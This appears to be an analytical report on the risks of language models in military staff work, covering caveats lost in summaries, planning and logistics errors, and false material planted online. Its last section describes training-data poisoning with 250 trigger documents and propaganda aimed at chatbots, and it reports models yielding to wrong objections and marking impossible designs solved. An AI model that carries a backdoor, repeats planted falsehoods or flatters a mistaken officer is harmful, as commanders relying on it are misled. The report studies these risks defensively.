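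In this study, telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty lowered the share of altered paraphrases of scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That balance reduces the average bias, but a commander acting on one summary isn't helped by an opposite error in another.

Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims when they set the models' randomness to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made shifts in certainty more common. The two studies measured different things on different models, so a staff cannot count on this setting to preserve its caveats.

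Whether a hedge survives summarization also depends on its type. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, which left the formal ones relatively more prominent. If this holds for intelligence, an analyst's "likely" may be kept more often than an informant's "I think so, but I wasn't there". An analyst working from the interview summary would then choose a likelihood term without seeing the informant's doubt.

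### Dissent and the pull of the majority

A dissent is especially easy to lose because it takes up little of the text and contradicts the rest. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested represented minority views less well than other views when summarising 1,000 public opinions on a question. Omission seems to be more common than misstatement, since *ARC* (2025) found more missing facts than factual errors in summaries of long legal and scientific texts.

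The space a summary gives to a dissent in an intelligence assessment should not depend on how many offices share it, because the one office that disagrees may be the only one that understands the equipment. Opinion surveys are therefore an imperfect guide to summarizing assessments, since a view held by 3% of people arguably deserves about 3% of a survey's summary.

### What "likely" means to a model

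Directive 203 defines "likely" and "probable" as a 55–80% chance, but a model might use them differently. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models to put numbers on 17 probability terms. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from those of surveyed people on 12 of them. For "likely", the medians were 15 percentage points apart. In Fortune (2026), Kejriwal gave the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while the reader assumes about 65%. Both numbers fall within the directive's range, but 80% is its upper limit, where "very likely" begins.

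In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, most of them newer than GPT-4, on 11 probability terms. The models' estimates were fairly close to human averages, though usually somewhat higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The directive's scale does not include "possible", but a careless summary may use it. Suppose an analyst writes that an attack is unlikely (20–45%) and a model shortens this to "an attack is possible". A second model that reads "possible" as 51% could then write that the chances are roughly even, which is one band higher than the analyst's estimate, though neither step looks like a serious mistake.

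Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent with themselves. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two other models, the difference was 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 points expected from answering 50 every time. Small models like these are the easiest for a unit to run on an offline computer.

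Neither study compares models with trained analysts, since both used surveys of other people. Even official definitions have varied. Sherman Kent, the CIA analyst who first studied these words systematically, set "probable" at 75%, give or take 12 points (63–87%), according to *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). A model may well have learned from documents that use either scale.

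Medicine has a similar problem with defined terms. European drug labels use "rare" for side effects in up to 1 in 1,000 people, but patients often misread the word, and Vanderbilt Health (2026) reports that models build on such misunderstandings. Putting the directive's table in the request might help. Having software copy the analyst's term unchanged is safer, because the model then does not have to interpret it.

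### Losses over several levels

If a caveat survives each condensation with probability s, and the losses are independent, its chance of surviving n levels is sⁿ. With s = 0.9 and four levels, the chance is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of such caveats are lost. An assessment with five caveats is less likely to keep them all, because each must survive all four levels, which makes 20 chances to lose one.

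| Survival at each level | One caveat after four levels | All five caveats after four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 1% |

A staff officer can't restore a dissent that somebody cut two levels earlier without going back to the original.

Belem and colleagues' results suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume each round of rewording loses hedges independently. They had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain in the first round, and 40% were more certain than the original after the fifth. If each round had independently made 20% of the remaining sentences more certain, the total would have been 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The sentences about scientific findings changed mostly in the first round. Perhaps the hedges that are easiest to lose go first. But these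 models only reworded single sentences, while a staff also has to shorten its text at each level, so it may lose more hedges.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

People also drop caveats. On 4 October 2002, when Congress was about to vote on the use of force, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons programs. US intelligence agencies had completed a classified estimate on the same subject three days earlier. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two texts.

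| Caveat | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Marker of a judgment | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Confidence | A box of confidence levels, some of them low | No box |
| Gap | "we have little specific information" on chemical stocks | Missing |
| Dissent | The Air Force disputes that Iraq's drones are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "most analysts" believe the drones are probably for biological attack |

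The public paper removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a text in which US intelligence later explained that such phrases mark an analytical assessment and do not imply proof.

Sometimes a hedge remained but applied to less of the claim. The classified text assessed that Iraq had begun making mustard gas, sarin and other agents again. The public paper stated as fact that Iraq was making chemical agents, "probably including" those, so the doubt covered only which agents it was making.

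The treatment of dissent was worse, because the dissenters were the experts. The Air Force, which dissented on drones, had the main responsibility for analysing them. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear specialists, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for a nuclear program. The State Department's analysts agreed, so the four agencies that analyse all kinds of sources were evenly split. But the public paper said "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for enriching uranium.

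The official responsible for the paper told the committee that he avoided "we" for purely stylistic reasons, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry. Others said they did not name the dissenting agencies because naming them might have shown Iraq which cover story would be believable. These are ordinary editorial reasons, and a model told to write impersonally could make the same harmful omissions.

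Nearly all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said they all did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, but the Carnegie Endowment also lists cuts that made the public version less alarming, such as the removal of a judgment that Iraq probably had genetically engineered biological agents.

The agencies wrote the classified estimate in about three weeks, and its key judgments already lacked some caveats. They stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts later told the committee that "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate, and one said the body of the estimate contained caveats missing from that sentence. The Senate report, in a conclusion reprinted by OnTheIssues, also describes "layering," in which analysts built new assessments on earlier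 judgments without carrying the uncertainties forward. Keeping every caveat would have shown readers how weak the evidence was, though the estimate would still have been wrong, since searchers never found the weapons.

### A fair human baseline

People lost caveats in the Iraq paper too, so a model's summary should not have to be perfect to be worth using. The paper does not show how often people lose caveats, because investigators examined it after a famous failure. Other figures for human writers vary widely. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison group of experts added few broad claims, but they were specialists writing for specialists. Belem and colleagues found altered certainty in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the scientific findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. They caution that the journalists had other goals and may have known more about the research.

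A fair comparison of staff officers and models would give both the same assessments, deadline and word limit. Someone would mark every caveat in the originals beforehand, and graders who did not know who wrote each summary would count how many it kept. A third group should edit model drafts, since many staffs will work that way. The count should give more weight to important caveats, because losing "low confidence" from the main judgment matters more than losing "possibly" from a background paragraph.

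### Remedies

**Structured fields** prevent the model from altering the most important caveats. The analyst who writes the assessment fills in separate fields for likelihood, confidence, sources, gaps and dissent, and software copies them unchanged into every later version while the model shortens only the prose. In the invented assessment, "low confidence" and the engineers' view would reach the commander however short the text became. The fields must be compulsory, because editors deleted the Iraq estimate's confidence box, which was a field of this kind. Readers may also skip the fields, and there is little room for them in a one-page brief. Where security prevents naming a dissenting agency, the field could still record that the agency with the most expertise disagrees.

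**Extraction before summarising** suits older documents without fields. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had a model list each film critic's opinions on aspects such as plot and acting, combined the lists with a mathematical procedure, and then had a model write the summary. Another model scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they showed disagreement. With the same writing method throughout, the extra steps raised LLaMA 3B's score from 1.18 to 6.55 but lowered GPT-5's from 6.66 to 5.35, so the approach may help a small offline model much more than a strong one.

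A headquarters should borrow only the first step, extraction. The combining procedure searches for the compromise that disagrees least with all the critics together. If one office thinks a brigade is preparing an attack and another thinks it is preparing flood relief, a compromise such as "the brigade may be preparing something" is useless. The extracted list should keep each dissent whole and name the office that holds it. Extraction can still miss a caveat, and every later step will then miss it too.

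Automatically comparing a summary with the original can catch some of the remaining losses. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for a judging model to use in checking whether a summary drops hedges, changes the strength of likelihood words or blurs who made a claim. Directive 203 fixes the vocabulary of likelihood, so simple software can detect a changed term without a judging model. Subtler shifts need a judging model, which will raise false alarms because people themselves agree only weakly about those shifts.

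The check has to start from the original assessment and look for each of its caveats in the summary. Checking only whether each summary sentence has a source would have passed the two sentences about the 4th Brigade. If there have been several rounds of summary, the check still has to use the first assessment, because a comparison with the previous summary would miss any caveat that had already been dropped. Staff at the next level may not have clearance to read the first assessment, so the office that holds it needs to run the check before sending the summary on.

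## Errors and omissions in staff estimates and courses of action

Unlike a summary, a staff estimate or plan has no single source document that a checker can compare it with. The writer has to work out from many documents what the situation requires, and the most serious mistake may be an omission.

### A test of mission analysis

US staffs begin planning with mission analysis, and every later step depends on it. Before anyone proposes a course of action, the staff reads its orders and the intelligence and lists the tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the assumptions, the risks and the information the commander still needs.

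*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on the task. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. In one, called Gulf Guardian, the United States protects Cuban civilians and prepares plans for regime change, which its leaders have not yet approved. The packets are deliberately incomplete, and they contain some unconfirmed reports and some conflicting figures from different offices.

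Each model wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model, GPT-5.6, marked them against 1,257 pass-or-fail items from the experts. Of these, 1,100 are requirements, which a good brief should meet. The other 157 are wrong moves, such as presenting a moderate-confidence judgment that an Iranian proxy was responsible for something as a confirmed fact. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and a wrong move costs 9 or 5:

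score = (points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) / points for all requirements

A complete brief can score far below an incomplete one if it includes a wrong move. Suppose a crisis had three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points. A brief that missed only the 2-point requirement and included no wrong moves would score 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that met all three but included a wrong move with a 9-point penalty would score (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

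### What the models left out

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right (avoiding a wrong move counts as right) and scored 0.57. The weakest, Gemma 4 31B, got 38% right and scored 0.30. The margins of error are about 0.08 either way, so the test cannot distinguish models with close scores.

Results for the sixteen main models show that they had the most trouble with points that no document states.

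| Source of the answer | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58% |
| The writer must combine several documents | 49% |
| The writer must infer it | 33% |

The models met 72% of the requirements about limits on the force but only 31% of those about what the commander still needs to know. They were better at describing the situation than at anticipating the decisions the commander would have to make.

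The briefs also omitted plain facts. The Gulf Guardian packet lists seven governments that might help, including Jamaica, which would patrol, and the Bahamas, which would take in refugees. One brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reader checking its citations would have found nothing wrong, but a staff officer would not have known which embassies to call. Another brief by the same model named all seven governments, so the omission was partly due to chance.

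Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the 31,882 missed requirements by keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete answers, and 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported content. They could not classify another 28% by keyword, and some of these may have been false statements.

The 1.6% is the share of requirements missed, not a hallucination rate. The requirements mostly test whether a point is present, and the judge never saw the packets. If a brief invented an enemy battalion that no requirement covered, the judge could not detect it and the score did not change.

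The wrong moves are a better measure of false content. Each model's briefs contained an average of between three and five, about two of them critical. Models made 27% of the possible wrong moves overall, but 44% in the part of the brief that lists known facts, where a typical mistake is to treat an unconfirmed report as established. This is another loss of caveats, and it is particularly harmful here because planners stop questioning whatever is on the list of facts.

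More accurate briefs were not necessarily more complete. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth overall. The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, including all five on one crisis.

### Limits of the test

The test's most important limit is that no people took it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so they spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. A human staff might meet 90% of the requirements or only 50%. Without a human score for comparison, the 62% result shows that a model's brief needs additions, but not whether a staff would do better without the model.

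The word limit also caused omissions. An average crisis has 110 requirements, which leaves about 27 words for each. Without the limit, the average score rose by 0.10 and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The limit therefore led the models to leave out some points they could have made, although choosing what to include is part of a staff's job. Giving the models more reasoning effort made little difference.

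Four qualified planners checked the judge by grading 190 of the same verdicts. They split evenly on 26. On the other 164, the judge agreed with their majority 78% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 between the judge and the majority and averaged 0.43 between pairs of planners. The judge therefore grades about as consistently as another planner would, but the planners often disagreed about whether a brief had met a requirement.

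The judge and the planners agreed least on wrong moves. In 22 verdicts on critical wrong moves, the planners' majority found the mistake twice and the judge found it ten times. Confusing instructions may explain part of this gap. A "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected thirteen items worded the other way round. Even so, the count of three to five wrong moves per brief is less certain than the finding about omissions, and may be too high.

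Most of the team works at Scale AI. Meta, which makes the top model, Muse Spark, bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. Judges from OpenAI and Google both put Muse Spark first, so judge bias probably doesn't explain its rank. It would still be useful for an outside group to repeat the test with its own packets.

### The Army War College examination

Experienced officers have also examined models directly, with a much more favourable result. The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tests its students' grasp of strategy in an oral exam. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that eight faculty members in three panels gave versions of this exam to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. The models answered aloud, without course materials, and the examiners asked follow-up questions as they would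 with a student.

No faculty member failed any model. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. But students need at least a B in each of three categories, and one of ChatGPT's category grades was a B−. All the examiners knew they were grading AI. Their comments ranged from placing the AI with the best students of the past five years to calling it "barely passing".

Some of the answers contained errors that would matter in a staff paper. ChatGPT described an outdated system for approving military equipment as if it were current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini said that multidomain operations, the Army's operational concept, was the concept for all the services.

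The results from the examination and MA-Bench can both be accurate because the two score different things. In the examination, a model can choose its own theories and historical examples, so the examiner has no list of points the answer must contain. If something important is missing, the examiner asks about it, and the rubric allows a B for material a student supplies only "when queried". A planning packet determines which facts matter, and MA-Bench gives no credit for a point the model would have made if someone had asked.

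The two tests also set different standards. The War College compared models with its students, while MA-Bench compared them with a list that experts had time to compile. An experienced colonel might pass the examination easily and still miss a third of the items on that list. MA-Bench also tested mostly newer models.

Follow-up questions would probably recover some of what a model's estimate leaves out, but only if the officer knows what to ask. Such questions can also do harm. Boyce and colleagues found that all four models tended to give in when challenged. If a senior officer wrongly objects to a correct estimate, the model may agree with the officer.

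### How one number changes a logistics estimate

Numerical errors are easier to define than missing judgments, but a wrong number can look just as convincing as a right one. Fuel is a good example. *Bulk Petroleum Computation Methods*, from a training course for Army supply specialists, explains how to estimate it for tracked combat vehicles. The planner multiplies the fuel a vehicle burns per hour in each mode, such as idling or driving across country, by the hours it will spend in that mode:

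fuel = vehicles × (rate₁ × hours₁ + rate₂ × hours₂ + …)

One heavy vehicle burns 10.8 gallons an hour at idle, about 44.6 on secondary roads and 56.6 across country. In a day with 5.2 hours at idle, 3.4 on secondary roads and 3.3 across country, it burns 395 gallons. A model that used the idle rate for all 11.9 hours would estimate 129 gallons, about a third of what the vehicle needs.

A hypothetical unit has 60 vehicles that each burn an average of 40 gallons an hour. To operate for 20 hours, it needs 60 × 40 × 20 = 48,000 gallons. The Army's M978 fuel truck holds 2,500 gallons, according to Defense Media Network, so the unit needs twenty trucks making one trip each (19.2 rounded up). If a language model uses 8 hours instead of 20, it calculates 19,200 gallons and eight trucks. Eight full trucks carry 20,000 gallons, which would last the unit 8 hours and 20 minutes.

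Other common mistakes have similar effects:

| Mistake | Fuel in the estimate | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48,000 gallons | 20 |
| Wrong planning factor: 8 hours instead of 20 | 19,200 gallons | 8 |
| Wrong unit: 48,000 litres instead of gallons | about 12,700 gallons | 6 |
| Wrong total: three companies need 16,000 gallons each, but the total says 42,000 | 42,000 gallons | 17 |
| Missing unit: ten attached vehicles left out | 40,000 gallons | 16 |
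| Wrong travel time: return journey forgotten, so each truck seems able to make two trips | 48,000 gallons | 10 |

Every row would look reasonable in a finished estimate. Only the wrong total contradicts other numbers on the page.

No one knows how often models make such mistakes in real logistics estimates. MA-Bench comes closest to measuring this. Its requirements on forces and resources include whether the planned flow of supplies is feasible. The models met 41% of the requirements in this category, but that score mostly reflects whether they covered the subject, not whether they calculated correctly.

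### What calculators and databases fix

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to fix. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 99.5 on multiplication when it reasoned at length but 30.9 when it reasoned as little as possible. The score measures how close the answers were to the correct ones, not the percentage that were correct. A model that passes the calculation to a calculator or a short program avoids this problem, and a spreadsheet will add up the companies' fuel correctly. Software can also catch the mistake with litres if it stores the unit with each number.

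Planning databases supply standard rates, so the model doesn't have to recall them. The U.S. Army's *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army* describes a program, updated every year, through which the Army has distributed its official planning factors. *The Logistics Estimation Workbook* (Green, 2016) describes another tool that uses similar rates to calculate supplies, transport and casualties for a brigade. Such tools long predate chatbots, and a staff that relied on a model's memory instead would be worse off.

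But someone still has to choose the right entry. The U.S. Army's *Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team* warns that consumption in a forest differs drastically from consumption in a desert. The number of operating hours may come from the commander's plan, which no database contains. If the plan calls for 20 hours and the model enters 8, the calculator will multiply 60 × 40 × 8 correctly, but the estimate will be less than half of what it should be.

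The figures that units report can also be wrong. Soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick, according to the U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI*. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, also from the Army, describes how units' irregular supply reports hinder planning. A model that accurately copies a wrong reading has not hallucinated, but its estimate can still leave trucks short of fuel.

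A model may also calculate correctly and still fail to notice that a plan is impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which had no valid answer because the load would make a steel beam collapse or the speed would burst a spinning disk. Claude Opus 5 calculated the collapse load very precisely when asked for it separately, yet it accepted 19 of 20 impossible beams and marked them "solved". Giving it a programming tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

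The wording of the request mattered more. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full answer with a single overall status. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all 40 and rejected none of the 40 valid designs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected every impossible design in the main tests without the narrower question.

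A logistics officer could ask a model for a schedule that delivers 48,000 gallons of fuel with eight trucks in one trip. The model might write a neat schedule even if the trucks cannot carry that much, so it would be safer to ask first, as a separate question, whether they can. The software should also print the inputs beside the result, because a fuel officer who would accept a result of "19,200 gallons" might question an input of "8 hours".

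### Early work on courses of action

After completing their estimates, staffs develop courses of action. U.S. Army guidance on CamoGPT and its Air Force counterpart suggests using chatbots to compare proposed courses of action and plan convoy routes. There is little public evidence on how well this works, partly because of secrecy, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*.

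In *COA-GPT*, an early public experiment from the Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo plan an attack across a river in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model wrote plans in seconds, and people could then ask for changes. The game awarded ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

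The best version of the system scored 3.4% below a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could change their orders throughout the battle. The score did not account for fuel or ammunition, so a plan could score well even if a real unit could not have supplied it.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

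In 2025, the US Air Force held three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team built planning tools, and officials compared the results with those of military staff working without them. In the published accounts, officials do not identify which tools used language models, so the results apply to AI planning software in general.

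After the first experiment, officials said the tools had made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, Breaking Defense reported. Accounts of the second experiment, in which the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets, conflicted. Major General Robert Claude said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

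The official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", according to Henley. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts could be true, because people's plans also contain errors and the release does not give the human error rate. If 70% of ten plans are valid, a commander has seven usable options, more than the people produced, but somebody has to find the three bad ones. Finding bad plans takes longer as the number of plans grows. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, and checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours.

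The general's example of a bad plan was an infrared-guided weapon assigned to a target under cloud. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors hallucinations in its headline. In this case, the software failed to account for the weather but apparently did not invent anything. The plan would have passed a check for invented facts if the weapon and the target were real.

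In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of these were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable, and that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said his team had seen no hallucinations. One participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions".

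The simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the 97% is little evidence that the Air Force had solved the earlier problem of tools choosing the wrong weapon for a cloudy day.

The comparison also favoured the software. Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant had only two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the background documents so that its software could use them. The Air Force compared people's typical result with the result of the best of several tools, and did not publish the other tools' results.

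Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did each of the 13 steps with 97% reliability and the errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no errors (0.97¹³).

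## False material planted in open sources

Much of what a headquarters knows about distant places comes from open sources, public material such as news sites, official statements and social media. The CIA's Osiris and similar tools use language models to summarise this material. An adversary can deliberately publish false figures in these sources, and planning software that starts from a wrong figure produces a wrong plan.

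### Two routes into an answer

An adversary's falsehood can reach a model's answers through training or live search. For training, a developer's software copies a web page into the huge collection of text that the model learns from. The falsehood may appear in answers months later, usually without a citation, and taking down the page does not remove it from the model. In live search, as in doctrine lookup, software finds pages when a user asks a question and passes them to the model. A new page can affect answers within hours, but the answers usually cite it, and the effect ends when the search stops returning the page.

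In February 2026 a technology journalist posted an article on his own website about winning a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact within about a day. They almost certainly found the article through live search, not in their training data as the title implies, because developers do not retrain their models overnight.

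An analyst can get some idea of how a false claim got into a model's answer by turning off web search and asking the question again. If the claim still appears, the model either learned it in training or made it up, and blocking websites will not help.

### Why thinly covered subjects are most exposed

Planted pages are more likely to mislead a tool about a subject that few other pages cover. Suppose a tool reads five pages before it answers. If 1,000 pages describe an aircraft carrier and an adversary wrote three of them, five pages picked at random would include a false one only about 1.5% of the time, and the other pages would probably contradict it. If only four pages mention a remote airfield and the adversary wrote three, the tool reads all four, and most of them are false. Real searches favour pages that closely match the question, so a false page about exactly that airfield is more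 likely to be picked.

Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. Secrecy creates data voids around many subjects intelligence staffs ask about. Few journalists visit remote bases, and when a state tests a new missile, its own announcement may be the only public description for weeks.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives a military example. In July 2026 Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. No mainstream outlet covered the village. When asked about it, Mistral Large answered that Russia had taken control, citing the Russian defence ministry without a caveat. Over eight attempts, its answers ranged from "no evidence" to stating the capture as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russian state media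 and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The best-known argument about planted material is that this network's real audience is AI systems. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, make this argument in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

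NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by a Russian fake news network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In NewsGuard's separate yearly audit of news topics, the share of answers with false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Part of that rise is probably because chatbots now decline fewer questions, since in 2024 most of them declined most questions about news and politics. The yearly audit also included prompts written to get around the models' safeguards. An intelligence analyst has little reason to write such prompts, so the overall rate may overstate the risk to a military staff.

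In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's conclusion. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three covered broad claims that the press had widely debunked. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Britain and four times in Switzerland, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

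None of the 34 came from the three broad prompts. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they find nothing better, and that there was little evidence of "grooming", the deliberate seeding of falsehoods for models to pick up. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and a different 13 might have given a very different rate.

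Later audits found rates between those two or higher. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a study in which the British think tank Demos tested how five models handled claims from a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning about the source. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). GDI looked specifically for data voids and collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of the two models it tested. About 70% of the answers repeated the claim, though many of them attributed or challenged it.

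| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Pravda stories, ten chatbots | 33% repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly narrow Kremlin claims, four chatbots | 5% supported the falsehood |
| Miller | One Russian operation's claims, five models | 16.6% served its aim |
| NPR | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories, six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk fully |
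| GDI | Data voids, two models | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

These rates do not show a trend, because the audits used different questions and different definitions of failure. NPR, for instance, counted muddled answers as failures.

The argument about motive is also not clear-cut. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. But a deliberate campaign would probably succeed first on subjects with few other sources, so citations confined to obscure subjects could appear with or without such a campaign. Their better argument is that the network translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk and does not seem to target gaps in coverage.

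Other Russian organisations do seem to aim at chatbots. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). They include plans for reference sites resembling Wikipedia and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots' answers. The documents are good evidence that the company intended to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. It created at least three of the reference sites, which the hosting provider later blocked.

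The motive matters less to a headquarters than its exposure to false material. Under both explanations, answers are worst where reliable coverage is thin, and many intelligence questions concern such subjects. GDI's rates are therefore probably a better guide for a staff than the 5% figure, though they would be too high for subjects that the press covers well. Sending analysts back to ordinary search engines would not solve the problem, because in NPR's test the first page of search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

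### What 250 documents can do in training

The chatbots in NPR's test had web access, so the results cannot show how much of the false material came from training. Evidence on training comes from experiments in which researchers control what a model learns.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

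A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the share of altered text was

420,000 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

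This result does not show that 250 web pages could make a leading chatbot report a missile base that does not exist. The trigger phrase had no other meaning in the training text, so nothing there contradicted the poisoned documents. A false claim about a real place has to compete with true ones, although there may be few of those in a data void. The models were also small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, more training on clean text weakened the attack.

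They also put the documents into the training set themselves. According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into a developer's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this step, including developers' filtering, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They concluded that outsiders could get material into the training data by adding it to public web pages.

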